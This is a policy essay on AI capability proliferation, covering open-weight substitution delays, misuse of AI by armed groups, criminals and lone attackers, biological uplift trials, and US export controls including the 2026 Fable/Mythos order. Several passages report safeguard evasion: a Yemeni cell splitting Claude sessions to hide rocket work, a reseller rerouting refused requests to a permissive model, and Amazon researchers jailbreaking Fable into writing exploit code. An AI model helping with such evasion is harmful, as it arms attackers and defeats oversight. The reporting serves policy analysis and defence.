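Suppose a government wanted the cyber abilities of Claude Opus 4.6 when the model came out in February 2026, but Anthropic and every other company with an equally good closed model refused. The government would have had to wait four months for a comparable model it could download. In June, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6.

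The length of the delay depends on the task. The UK AI Security Institute also found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on narrow cyber tasks, but on longer exercises in simulated networks GLM-5.2 performed only about as well as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. If Anthropic and its competitors had withheld that ability in November, the government would have waited seven months for an equivalent. The delay depends even more on what other suppliers do. If one competitor with an equally good model had agreed to sell in March, the delay in the first case would have been one month. If Z.ai had kept its weights private, the government would still have been waiting in July.

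Other measurements of the gap between open-weight and closed models give similar delays:

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Ability | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The most capable since January | Overall | 4 on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 |

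It is unclear whether the gap is closing. The UK institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, which suggests that it is. Axios suggested that Kimi had almost eliminated the American lead, partly because it placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a public ranking of text models. But such a ranking is a poor guide to skill at cyberattacks, and three months later Epoch found that the best open-weight model was still at least six months behind in that skill.

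Whether a four-month delay matters depends on what the customer wants to do. In a two-year war, it is a sixth of the time. A group planning a single break-in may only have to postpone it, unless the target's owners fix the flaws in the meantime. Companies can also refuse to supply each new model as it appears. The customer then stays several months behind for as long as the gap lasts, while its opponents may have the current version.

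The formula leaves out considerations on both sides. A customer who downloads a model needs chips and staff to run it, so the real delay is probably longer than an estimate based on test scores. On the other hand, CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyber exploits, and nobody can cut off a customer who has a private copy. A company that refuses hosted access might therefore push the customer towards a model with fewer restrictions and no supervision. This is a reason to be careful about refusing customers the company has doubts about, though a weak one when the customer's intentions are plainly bad.

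Companies also affect how soon a substitute becomes available. Dotterrer points out that leading laboratories publish technical reports and training methods, and DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with techniques from Western research. A company that turns a customer away but publishes its methods shortens the wait for a substitute.

Substitution therefore weakens the second premise but does not defeat it. Private decisions often affect when and on what terms a recipient gets a capability, but only sometimes whether it gets one at all.

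### What governments can compel

Governments have powerful ways to make firms obey. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with state security organs when asked, as the Belfer Center notes. In the United States, Kris writes, officials have reportedly taken shares and revenue from important firms, and new procurement rules let the government put what it buys to "any lawful use". The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company ruled out two military uses of Claude. If a government can always overrule a company, one might say that every decision the company makes is really the government's.

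But overruling a company takes time, and the government must first find out what the company has decided. That may work for a contract that runs for years, but it comes too late once a model's weights are published. As of August 2026, the White House's framework for reviewing the cyber risks of new models was voluntary and covered only certain closed ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The framework therefore reportedly gave officials no say in the release of open models, which they would be least able to undo.

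Officials may also compel a company to act for reasons unrelated to proliferation. A rule that the US military may use a product for any lawful purpose stops the company from restricting one customer's lawful uses, but does not determine which other governments, firms or individuals the company should serve.

Companies have more room to resist governments than older arms makers had, which Kris attributes partly to their sources of income. A traditional defence contractor sells mostly to its own government and to foreign armed forces that the government approves, so it has good reason to comply. Microsoft and Amazon have civilian and foreign customers whose business they could lose by complying. Courts can also block attempts to compel companies, and American judges have disagreed over whether the Anthropic designation was legitimate.

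Governments direct some private decisions much more closely than others. A Chinese developer has less freedom than an American one to refuse its own government, and a state-owned arms maker may have very little. Even so, a company that is legally required to help when asked still makes its own decisions where the government has made no request.

### State duties and private authority

Because every company operates under some state's law, one could accept the first three premises and still say that states should bear all the duties, as they do under Resolution 1540 and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Each government would then regulate its own firms. Governments have the courts, police and legislatures to do this, and a firm that serves customers worldwide would not have to set its own foreign policy.

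Studying states alone is enough only if their laws leave companies no important decisions to make. Malaysia's laws did not cover the centrifuge parts that SCOPE made, and most of the rules for new AI models do not yet exist. Before legislators can write those rules, they have to know which private decisions affect who gets the capability. Studying companies is therefore useful even to someone who thinks that only states should have duties.

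The more serious worry is that such an analysis could give companies a role nobody elected them to fill. Kris writes that the trouble with companies' power over security is that they "don't answer to the voters", a criticism he applies equally to Elon Musk and to Anthropic's officers and directors. A firm that governments consult about proliferation may come to seem entitled to decide who receives a weapon. According to the Belfer Center, the US Army has already given senior people from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir places in a new unit called Detachment 201.

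Studying a company's decisions does not in itself give the company authority. Investigators had to understand what Khan's middlemen did, and nobody thought this entitled the middlemen to a say in policy. The risk of giving companies authority comes later, when a government relies on them to refuse dangerous customers and lets them decide who is dangerous.

Kris suggests that if governments forbid companies to limit how officials use their products, legislators may need to set stricter limits of their own. He also suggests that governments buy from several suppliers, so that no single one can dictate terms. But he does not assume that more state control is always safer, because the same firms serve both armies and civilians, and a government that dominates them also gains influence over news, science and markets. Voters could therefore lose something whether or not the state takes more control.

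The fourth premise is also hard to apply in practice because it refers to everyone whose decisions make a difference. Read literally, that could include computer science teachers and cooling-fan makers. An analyst with limited time can use the delay calculation to choose, and should begin with the suppliers that would take longest to replace. Stanford HAI notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, makes almost every leading AI chip. Nobody could replace it in four months, whereas SCOPE could probably have replaced its aluminium supplier within weeks.

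### Personal data in commercial models

Companies also make important choices before they have a finished model to sell. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) object that policy has focused on whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and therefore on limiting computing power and the release of model weights. They argue that this focus overlooks intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR), a military capability that commercial models are already spreading.

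Their argument begins with the large amounts of personal information that developers scrape from the internet or buy from brokers to train commercial models. Information that helps a company direct an advertisement at someone can also help an army find that person. Their main precedent is a group of Israeli systems, Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, which relied on personal data and which they say facilitated a significant civilian death toll in Gaza. They acknowledge that none of the three is a general model of the kind that powers chatbots.

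They also argue that keeping the weights private does not protect this information. An attacker can query a model over the internet to test whether a particular record was in its training data, or to recover some of that data. Methods for removing a record from a trained model are unreliable and can expose the record. In 2024 the United States restricted bulk sales of Americans' personal data to "countries of concern", but the restriction did not cover models trained on such data. Khlaaf and her colleagues propose extending such restrictions to these models and suggest that policymakers consider removing personal data from training. They add that armed forces may need to keep their systems entirely separate from commercial models.

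The authors were right that armed forces would come to rely on commercial models. In 2024 most of their examples were sales pitches, such as Microsoft's suggestion that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers interpret a battlefield. Two years later, Central Command was using Claude in an actual operation. But the authors go too far in calling the debate over publishing weights futile. Outsiders would not still be months behind if they could easily copy a closed model by querying it.

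They also have little evidence that anyone has found a target by extracting personal data from a model. An army that wants to find someone needs to know where that person is today, and a data broker or a phone network is a much better source for that than a model trained months ago. They give a more worrying example from 2024, when someone connected Meta's smart glasses to a commercial face-recognition service and gave the web pages it found to a language model, which worked out a stranger's name and job. The personal details were on those pages, so removing them from the model's training data would not have prevented this. Face-search companies and data brokers can therefore be important suppliers too, although no count of models or chips includes them.

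## Armed groups, criminals and lone attackers as recipients

Armed groups, criminals and lone attackers rarely place an order that a company could refuse. They buy a drone in a shop, open an account under a false name or use a login stolen from a paying customer. The best records of what they have obtained cover cheap drones and help with computer crime. The evidence on biological weapons is mostly experiments, company assessments and forecasts.

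### How US and Chinese experts classify the risk

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and national security. Four participants wrote *AI risks from non-state actors*, which Brookings published in 2026. It consists of four separately signed essays, although Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* describes it as a report on a common understanding.

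Kyle Chan's essay lists seven ways that individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups could misuse AI: cyberattacks, deepfakes and misinformation, phishing, biological and chemical weapons, collecting data on targets, planning attacks, and autonomous weapons. Chan distinguishes help that lets a group do what it already can faster or on a larger scale from help that gives it an ability it lacked. Only the second is proliferation in the strict sense. His examples are all hypothetical, so the list is a guide to what to look for, but it cannot show how common any of these misuses are.

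Qi Haotian classifies the risk by five features: how much AI adds to an actor's existing skill, how fast and widely the harm can spread, how hard it is to identify the attacker, whether AI is combined with another sensitive field such as biology, and how weak the local rules and policing are. He argues that the danger comes from combinations of these features. A biological design tool, for example, is most dangerous where laboratories have little oversight and materials cross borders easily. On this view, the same model can pose a small risk in one country and a large one in another, a difference that cannot be shown in a list of misuses.

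Zheng Lefeng, comparing AI with nuclear weapons, writes that the nuclear regime kept the bomb from terrorists indirectly, through controls on materials, states' duties to regulate firms and individuals, and a shared belief that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. He thinks controls on materials would work less well for AI because it is too cheap and too commercial, and he would concentrate on preventing the most catastrophic uses. Michael O'Hanlon writes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help arms inspectors.

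Chan and Zheng worry that attackers will choose whichever US or Chinese models are least restricted. Chan therefore proposes common safety guidelines, shared information about attackers and an emergency line between the two governments. In May 2026 the US Treasury secretary said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*.

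### Commercial drones

Islamic State was an early user of shop-bought drones as weapons. In October 2016 one of its booby-trapped drones killed two Kurdish fighters in northern Iraq, and during the battle for Mosul its members dropped small munitions from commercial quadcopters. Kozlowskyj (2025), in *The Weaponisation of Commercial Drones by Insurgent Groups*, writes that insurgents increasingly use drones costing less than $1,000 for surveillance and simultaneous attacks, and that existing air defences struggle to detect them. People fly most of these drones by remote control, and the groups gained cheap flight and a camera but little or no AI.

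There appears to be no well-documented attack in which an armed group's drone chose its own target. The most often cited case, from Libya in 2020, involved Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones and forces allied with the UN-recognised government. A UN panel wrote that the drones had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but did not establish that they had killed anyone that way.

Some private individuals have tried to build such a weapon. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a small team in Russia that used its Claude model to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The design let an onboard model select targets, including people, and order a detonation without a human decision. The team tested its code in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards.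 Anthropic thinks the team members were freelancers with ties to a regional university. They claimed to have funding from the defence ministry, among others, but Anthropic could not verify this. If the claim is true, they may have been closer to a small defence contractor than to an independent group.

Other groups' ability to acquire autonomous weapons depends on the type of weapon. *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk*, a 2024 paper from the London defence institute RUSI, divides these weapons into three categories. "Minimum viable products" are improvised from homemade and commercial parts, "military off-the-shelf" systems are standard products for armed forces, and "boutique" systems are specially built. RUSI considers the improvised kind the greatest proliferation risk, because non-state actors can already obtain the software, hardware and expertise for a minimally working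 weapon.

A group would normally need a friendly state, a corrupt official or a captured stockpile to get an off-the-shelf system. The Houthi movement in Yemen, for instance, has received much of its longer-range weaponry from Iran. A custom-built system would be even harder to obtain and maintain, because few people outside the program that made it would know how it works.

RUSI adds that groups will build improvised weapons "if they see benefit" in them. A remotely piloted drone is already accurate, and its pilot can change targets or call off an attack. Autonomy is most useful when an enemy jams the radio link or when a group has more drones than pilots. An insurgent fighting a modern army may face jamming every day, but a lone attacker in a city probably will not. This may explain why autonomous attacks by armed groups are hard to find even though the parts are on sale.

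Forecasts go well beyond what has been documented. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) warned that once somebody adapted the software of civilian drones for killing, its global spread would be inevitable. Lowy Institute's *High-tech drones are changing warfare* predicts that terrorists will learn from Ukraine, but acknowledges that most drone incidents so far had no malicious intent. The Russian team's work supports the part of Russell's warning about people trying to adapt such software, but it is not evidence that the code has spread to armed groups.

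Drone makers have tried to restrict where their drones can fly and where they are sold. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates the consumer market, used software to stop its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive sites. In 2017 it extended these no-fly zones to large parts of Iraq and Syria, apparently in response to Islamic State. Owners with modified software could still fly there. In April 2022 DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine, saying it did not want its products used in combat, but soldiers and volunteers on both sides kept buying them through other countries.

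A software limit stays on a drone through each resale unless someone removes it, whereas a sales ban affects only the first buyer. But the company can easily withdraw the limit, as DJI did in the United States in January 2025, when it replaced its compulsory no-fly zones with warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

Autonomy modules are small computers that let an ordinary drone follow a target by camera. The companies that sell them have more control over who their customers are because they mainly sell to armed forces. In July 2025 Auterion, a US-German firm, announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 such kits under a Pentagon contract, so a government had approved the recipient. But such a kit turns a commercial drone into something close to RUSI's improvised category, and fighters can recover the kit from a crashed drone.

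### Weapons engineers, hackers and bombers

Anthropic's report also contains the most serious case of an armed group using a general model. A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to develop guidance software for a rocket, and was also working on a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic does not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* concludes from the context that it was the Houthis. The Houthis govern much of northern Yemen, but the UN recognises a different government, so they would count as a non-state actor under Resolution 1540.

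The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the code. Its members adapted an open-source autopilot and split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The cell then test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, because within hours its members were asking Claude what had gone wrong.

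So Claude did the work of software engineers for people who already had rockets and knew how to build them. Anthropic says that every actor in its other cases of weapons development also already had the relevant hardware and expertise. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some military tasks that once required scarce experts. The failed test suggests that integration was still a problem, as Montgomery's account of technology adoption would predict. Banning the accounts may have had a limited effect, since the cell had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

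Criminals have benefited more immediately. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found them adding AI to their existing methods. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, used it to make its work more efficient and error-free. IT Brew (2025) reported that OpenAI saw no evidence of attackers using its models to produce new offensive capabilities. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) noted that offenders combine AI with ordinary websites and social-media accounts and may use different models at different stages.

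By September 2026 Anthropic was describing a larger case, in which suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used Claude to search for passwords, break into companies and sort what they took. One affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login credentials, covering over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. The affiliates also stole victims' keys to AI services and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the AI company was supplying the attackers through a customer's account without the customer's knowledge.

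The two companies' findings are compatible because OpenAI looked for new kinds of attack, while Anthropic judged speed, scale and depth. ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and there is no comparison group of similar criminals working without AI. Anthropic's view that such campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier is therefore an informed judgement, though the 34-hour theft makes it plausible.

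Both companies also see only the use of their own services. A group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would not appear in either company's records, so the reports probably miss some of the most careful offenders. But Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is.

Evidence about lone attackers comes mainly from the police. In January 2025 a serving US special-forces soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, injuring seven people, and shot himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives. OpenAI replied that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had included warnings. Four months later a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The FBI said he had also used an AI chat program to get information about explosives. The attacker was the only person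 killed in each case. Neither case shows whether AI made the attack possible or only replaced an internet search.

Anthropic's report includes five biological cases, and none involved a novice or a known terrorist. The people involved were all working scientists, several of them in state-supported programs, and Anthropic does not allege that they meant harm. One group of virologists reached Claude through a reseller that hid their location. When Claude refused a request, the reseller sent it to a competitor's more permissive model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. A terrorist with money could presumably use the same kind of reseller, and the AI company would have to detect the customer behind the reseller.

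### Experiments with novices

Researchers call the extra ability a person gains from AI "uplift", and measure it against what similar people can do with an internet search. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on biology problems they could solve on a computer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), non-experts wrote attack plans as part of Amazon's testing of a model before release. The AI company Reflection ran a much smaller planning exercise for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

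| Study | Participants and task | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, computer problems | Several models v internet only | 4.16 times more accurate with models |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | Several models v internet only | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, written plans | One unreleased model v internet only | Material uplift for radiological plans; none for chemical, biological or nuclear |
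| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A small group of novices, five hours of planning | Beam v Kimi K3 | No material uplift found from either |

In Zhang's study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many people did not know what to ask or when to trust the answer.

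Hong's participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, without instructions, on tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus common in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also tested staff with no laboratory experience, but it was too small to show whether AI helped.

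With only nine successes, Hong's trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval for the AI group's relative success ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, again with wide uncertainty. The trial's main result showed no significant difference, but this does not prove that AI made no difference.

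*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the records of a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and then join them. It suggests that the weak result had more to do with the choice of pieces and method, and less to do with a lack of manual skill, than the original count implied. The original study counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the correct pieces, of whom only 12 (21 percent) completed the task. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces and then used those. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a workable method, and 12 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded.

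That higher figure may overstate how well the others would have done had they also chosen correctly, since the people who did may have been better in the laboratory too. Even so, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. Hong's result is therefore a poor guide to what a current model would do.

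Amazon's study is more recent and larger, but nobody carried out the plans. Experts scored them without knowing which ones had involved AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if AI significantly improved both new plans and revisions of old ones, by at least a tenth of the scoring scale. This strict rule makes a false alarm unlikely, but it makes researchers more likely to miss a real effect that appears in only one of the two comparisons. For example, AI improved the practical side of revised chemical plans without meeting the full test. Amazon then added safeguards and retested the model, which no longer exceeded the threshold for radiological plans.

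Reflection's trial instead tested whether releasing Beam would add to the danger from Kimi K3, a model already available. The result was not statistically significant, and comparing two models cannot show how much either helps beyond what an internet search provides. Judging each release against the last one is also a problem, because each new model may add only a little while the total help available to an attacker keeps growing.

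Anthropic's assessments of its newest models are more worrying than any of these trials. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* said that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed for a novel one. These judgements concern what the models can do and carry some uncertainty, and Anthropic restricts access to Mythos 5.1 and adds biological safeguards to the Fable models. Even so, the assessments make it unwise to treat the Amazon result as typical of the strongest models.

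These findings do not directly give a probability of attack. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a fivefold uplift in a future trial would imply. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The forecast is conditional on a result that no laboratory trial has yet found.

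### Aum Shinrikyo and the role of information

People who doubt that AI matters much here often argue that information was never the main obstacle. Their best example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s. It had thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars, its own buildings and several trained scientists. The police largely left it alone because they were wary of interfering with a religious organisation.

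Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks, with botulinum toxin and anthrax, are not known to have made anyone ill. The cult's chemists did produce the nerve agent sarin, which killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The cult planned to make sarin by the tonne, but the expensive factory it built for this never worked properly. The Tokyo attack used an impure batch made in a hurry.

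Aum's chemical program fits the sceptics' claim well. Its chemists knew what they wanted to make but struggled most to produce it safely, in quantity and in secret. Amazon's finding of no material uplift for chemical plans also supports the claim, although it concerned non-experts.

Aum's biological program fits the sceptics' argument less well. Later analysis matched the cult's anthrax to a harmless strain used in animal vaccines. The scientific literature available to Aum explained the difference between strains, but a group can still choose the wrong one if nobody competent checks its work. In the sceptics' argument, "information" covers both published facts and advice about a particular mistake. Aum had plenty of published facts, and a language model would mainly contribute advice of this kind.

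SecureBio scientists Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) also argue against relying on attackers' inexperience. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory work to argue that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only foundational skills. This is expert opinion, and Hong's trial is some evidence against it, since about 19 in 20 novices failed to finish even with a good laboratory and no need for secrecy.

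Aum's members were not novices, however. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that researchers should measure uplift separately for each kind of actor. Lone attackers gain information but still have to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment to turn the same information into results. The trials with novices are therefore weak evidence of what a modern Aum could do. Anthropic's biological cases are closer to Aum's situation, because they involved trained people with laboratories. In one, Claude took about an hour to draft a complete grant application, including the experimental design, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox.

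Current models weaken the sceptics' claim most for a group like Aum, with people and equipment but no specialist to correct its errors, although AI advice would not have given Aum a working factory. They weaken it much less for a lone novice.

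## Export, release and access: when AI capability is transferred

The rocket engineers in Yemen used Claude over the internet without having a copy of it, and Anthropic could examine their requests and close their accounts. It is unclear whether such access counts as an export, because lawmakers designed export controls for goods that cross a border and for documents or files that someone hands over. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's two newest models.

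### Five kinds of transfer

A supplier can ship a physical item, such as a chip or a drone. It can also send a model's weights to a chosen recipient, publish them for anyone to download, or keep them and sell hosted access. A recipient can also take a capability without the supplier's consent, by stealing the weights or distilling the model.

| Transfer | Who decides | Who can observe it | Can anyone undo it? |
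|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment of an item | The seller, with a government licence if the item needs one | The seller, the carrier and customs officers | Sometimes: officials can seize goods on the way, and the seller can withhold parts and repairs |
| Transfer of weights | The developer, or anyone else who holds a copy | Usually only the two parties | Only if the recipient deletes every copy |
| Publication | The developer | Everyone can see the release, but nobody can see all the users | No |
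| Hosted access | The company that runs the model | That company, which can log each request | Yes for future use, but users keep the answers they already have |
| Taking without consent | The recipient | The supplier, if it notices | No: the supplier can only prevent more of it |

A private transfer can turn into a public release. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted online a model that the French company had shared only with that customer, and within days anyone could have the file.

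R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where physical chokepoints exist, because officials monitor the use of exported goods by tracking inventories and serial numbers. This is a good objection to controls on model weights that have already left the developer. It is less convincing for hosted access, where every request goes through the company's servers and the company can refuse to answer, though it is hard for the company to know whom to refuse.

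### What US law counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover dual-use goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. For example, a centrifuge is a controlled good, and instructions for building one can be controlled technology.

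Sending any of these abroad is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Seattle shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague on a work visa, this counts as an export to Canada. A colleague with a green card would not count as a foreign person, because the rule exempts lawful permanent residents.

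A release has to reveal something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that, under a 2016 rule, briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is having potential access to technology. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs and people can't easily read. A foreign employee can therefore use a controlled program in an American office without causing a deemed export, as long as nobody shows them the source code.

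The regulations do not cover published material. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download needs no licence, even if it would need one to send the same file privately to one foreign customer. The exclusion seems backwards if the aim is to limit who gets a capability, since publication reaches far more people. But it also protects free access to information, and officials could hardly license each copy of a file that is already public. Lawyers still disagree about whether weights count as speech.

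### The 2025 control on model weights

The US government first tried to control weights directly in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) added the weights of advanced models to the control list under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. The threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. A developer with 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach it in roughly four months. Meta trained its largest open-weight model of 2024 with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

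Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as covering certain advanced closed-weight models. The control exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open one. This fits the delay calculation above, because withholding a closed model achieves little if the customer can download a better one. But the threshold was based on computing rather than ability, and the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, so a developer could soon match a controlled model while staying under the limit.

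A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to most of the world, with an exception for firms that were based in close allies and stored the weights securely. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. It treated hosted access differently, expressly allowing approved foreign data centres to offer customers access to a model over the internet. The conditions for those data centres also expressly did not prevent the intentional publication of weights, data or code.

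To guard against theft, the storage conditions required a data centre to keep controlled weights on dedicated machines, vet its staff, and limit how quickly data could leave through any connection to the weights. Stricter rules applied to any connection fast enough to copy the whole model in six months or less. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in six months at about 127 kilobytes a second, slower than an ordinary home broadband connection.

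No company ever had to meet these conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security had given exporters 120 days, until 15 May 2025, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to comply with the main security conditions. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mostly about rented chips, rescinded it and noted that nobody had ever enforced it.

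### The order to Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, who used it for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

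At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to tell which users were foreign, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed online.

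The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks described the bypass as making a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. It called the order a misunderstanding.

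Anthropic's later tests support its account of this particular flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that eight other models could write the same demonstration, including Anthropic's much smaller Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if it is right, the order did not delay anyone who wanted this kind of help, because they could get it elsewhere. The government may have been more worried that someone would find a broader bypass and reach the full abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic says is better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Testers had not found such a bypass, though Anthropic expected that somebody eventually would.

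The Commerce Department relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos to a list of named American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The permission covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. In the letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the restrictions on Fable and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, including for deemed exports, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

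*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three concessions Anthropic had made by then: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more of programmers' harmless requests.

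### Whether hosted access is an export

The 12 June letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to impose a licence requirement on one company. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish it or consult anyone. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

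Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the letter's two legal grounds. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

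Neither ground fits the order well. Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might want the models' reported cyber abilities, but a provision about Chinese or Russian military intelligence does not explain why a Canadian law firm should lose access. The department could answer that a company that cannot tell the law firm from an intelligence officer has to block both. That argument depends on how well Fable's safeguards worked, because an intelligence officer who could get only harmless answers would pose little threat.

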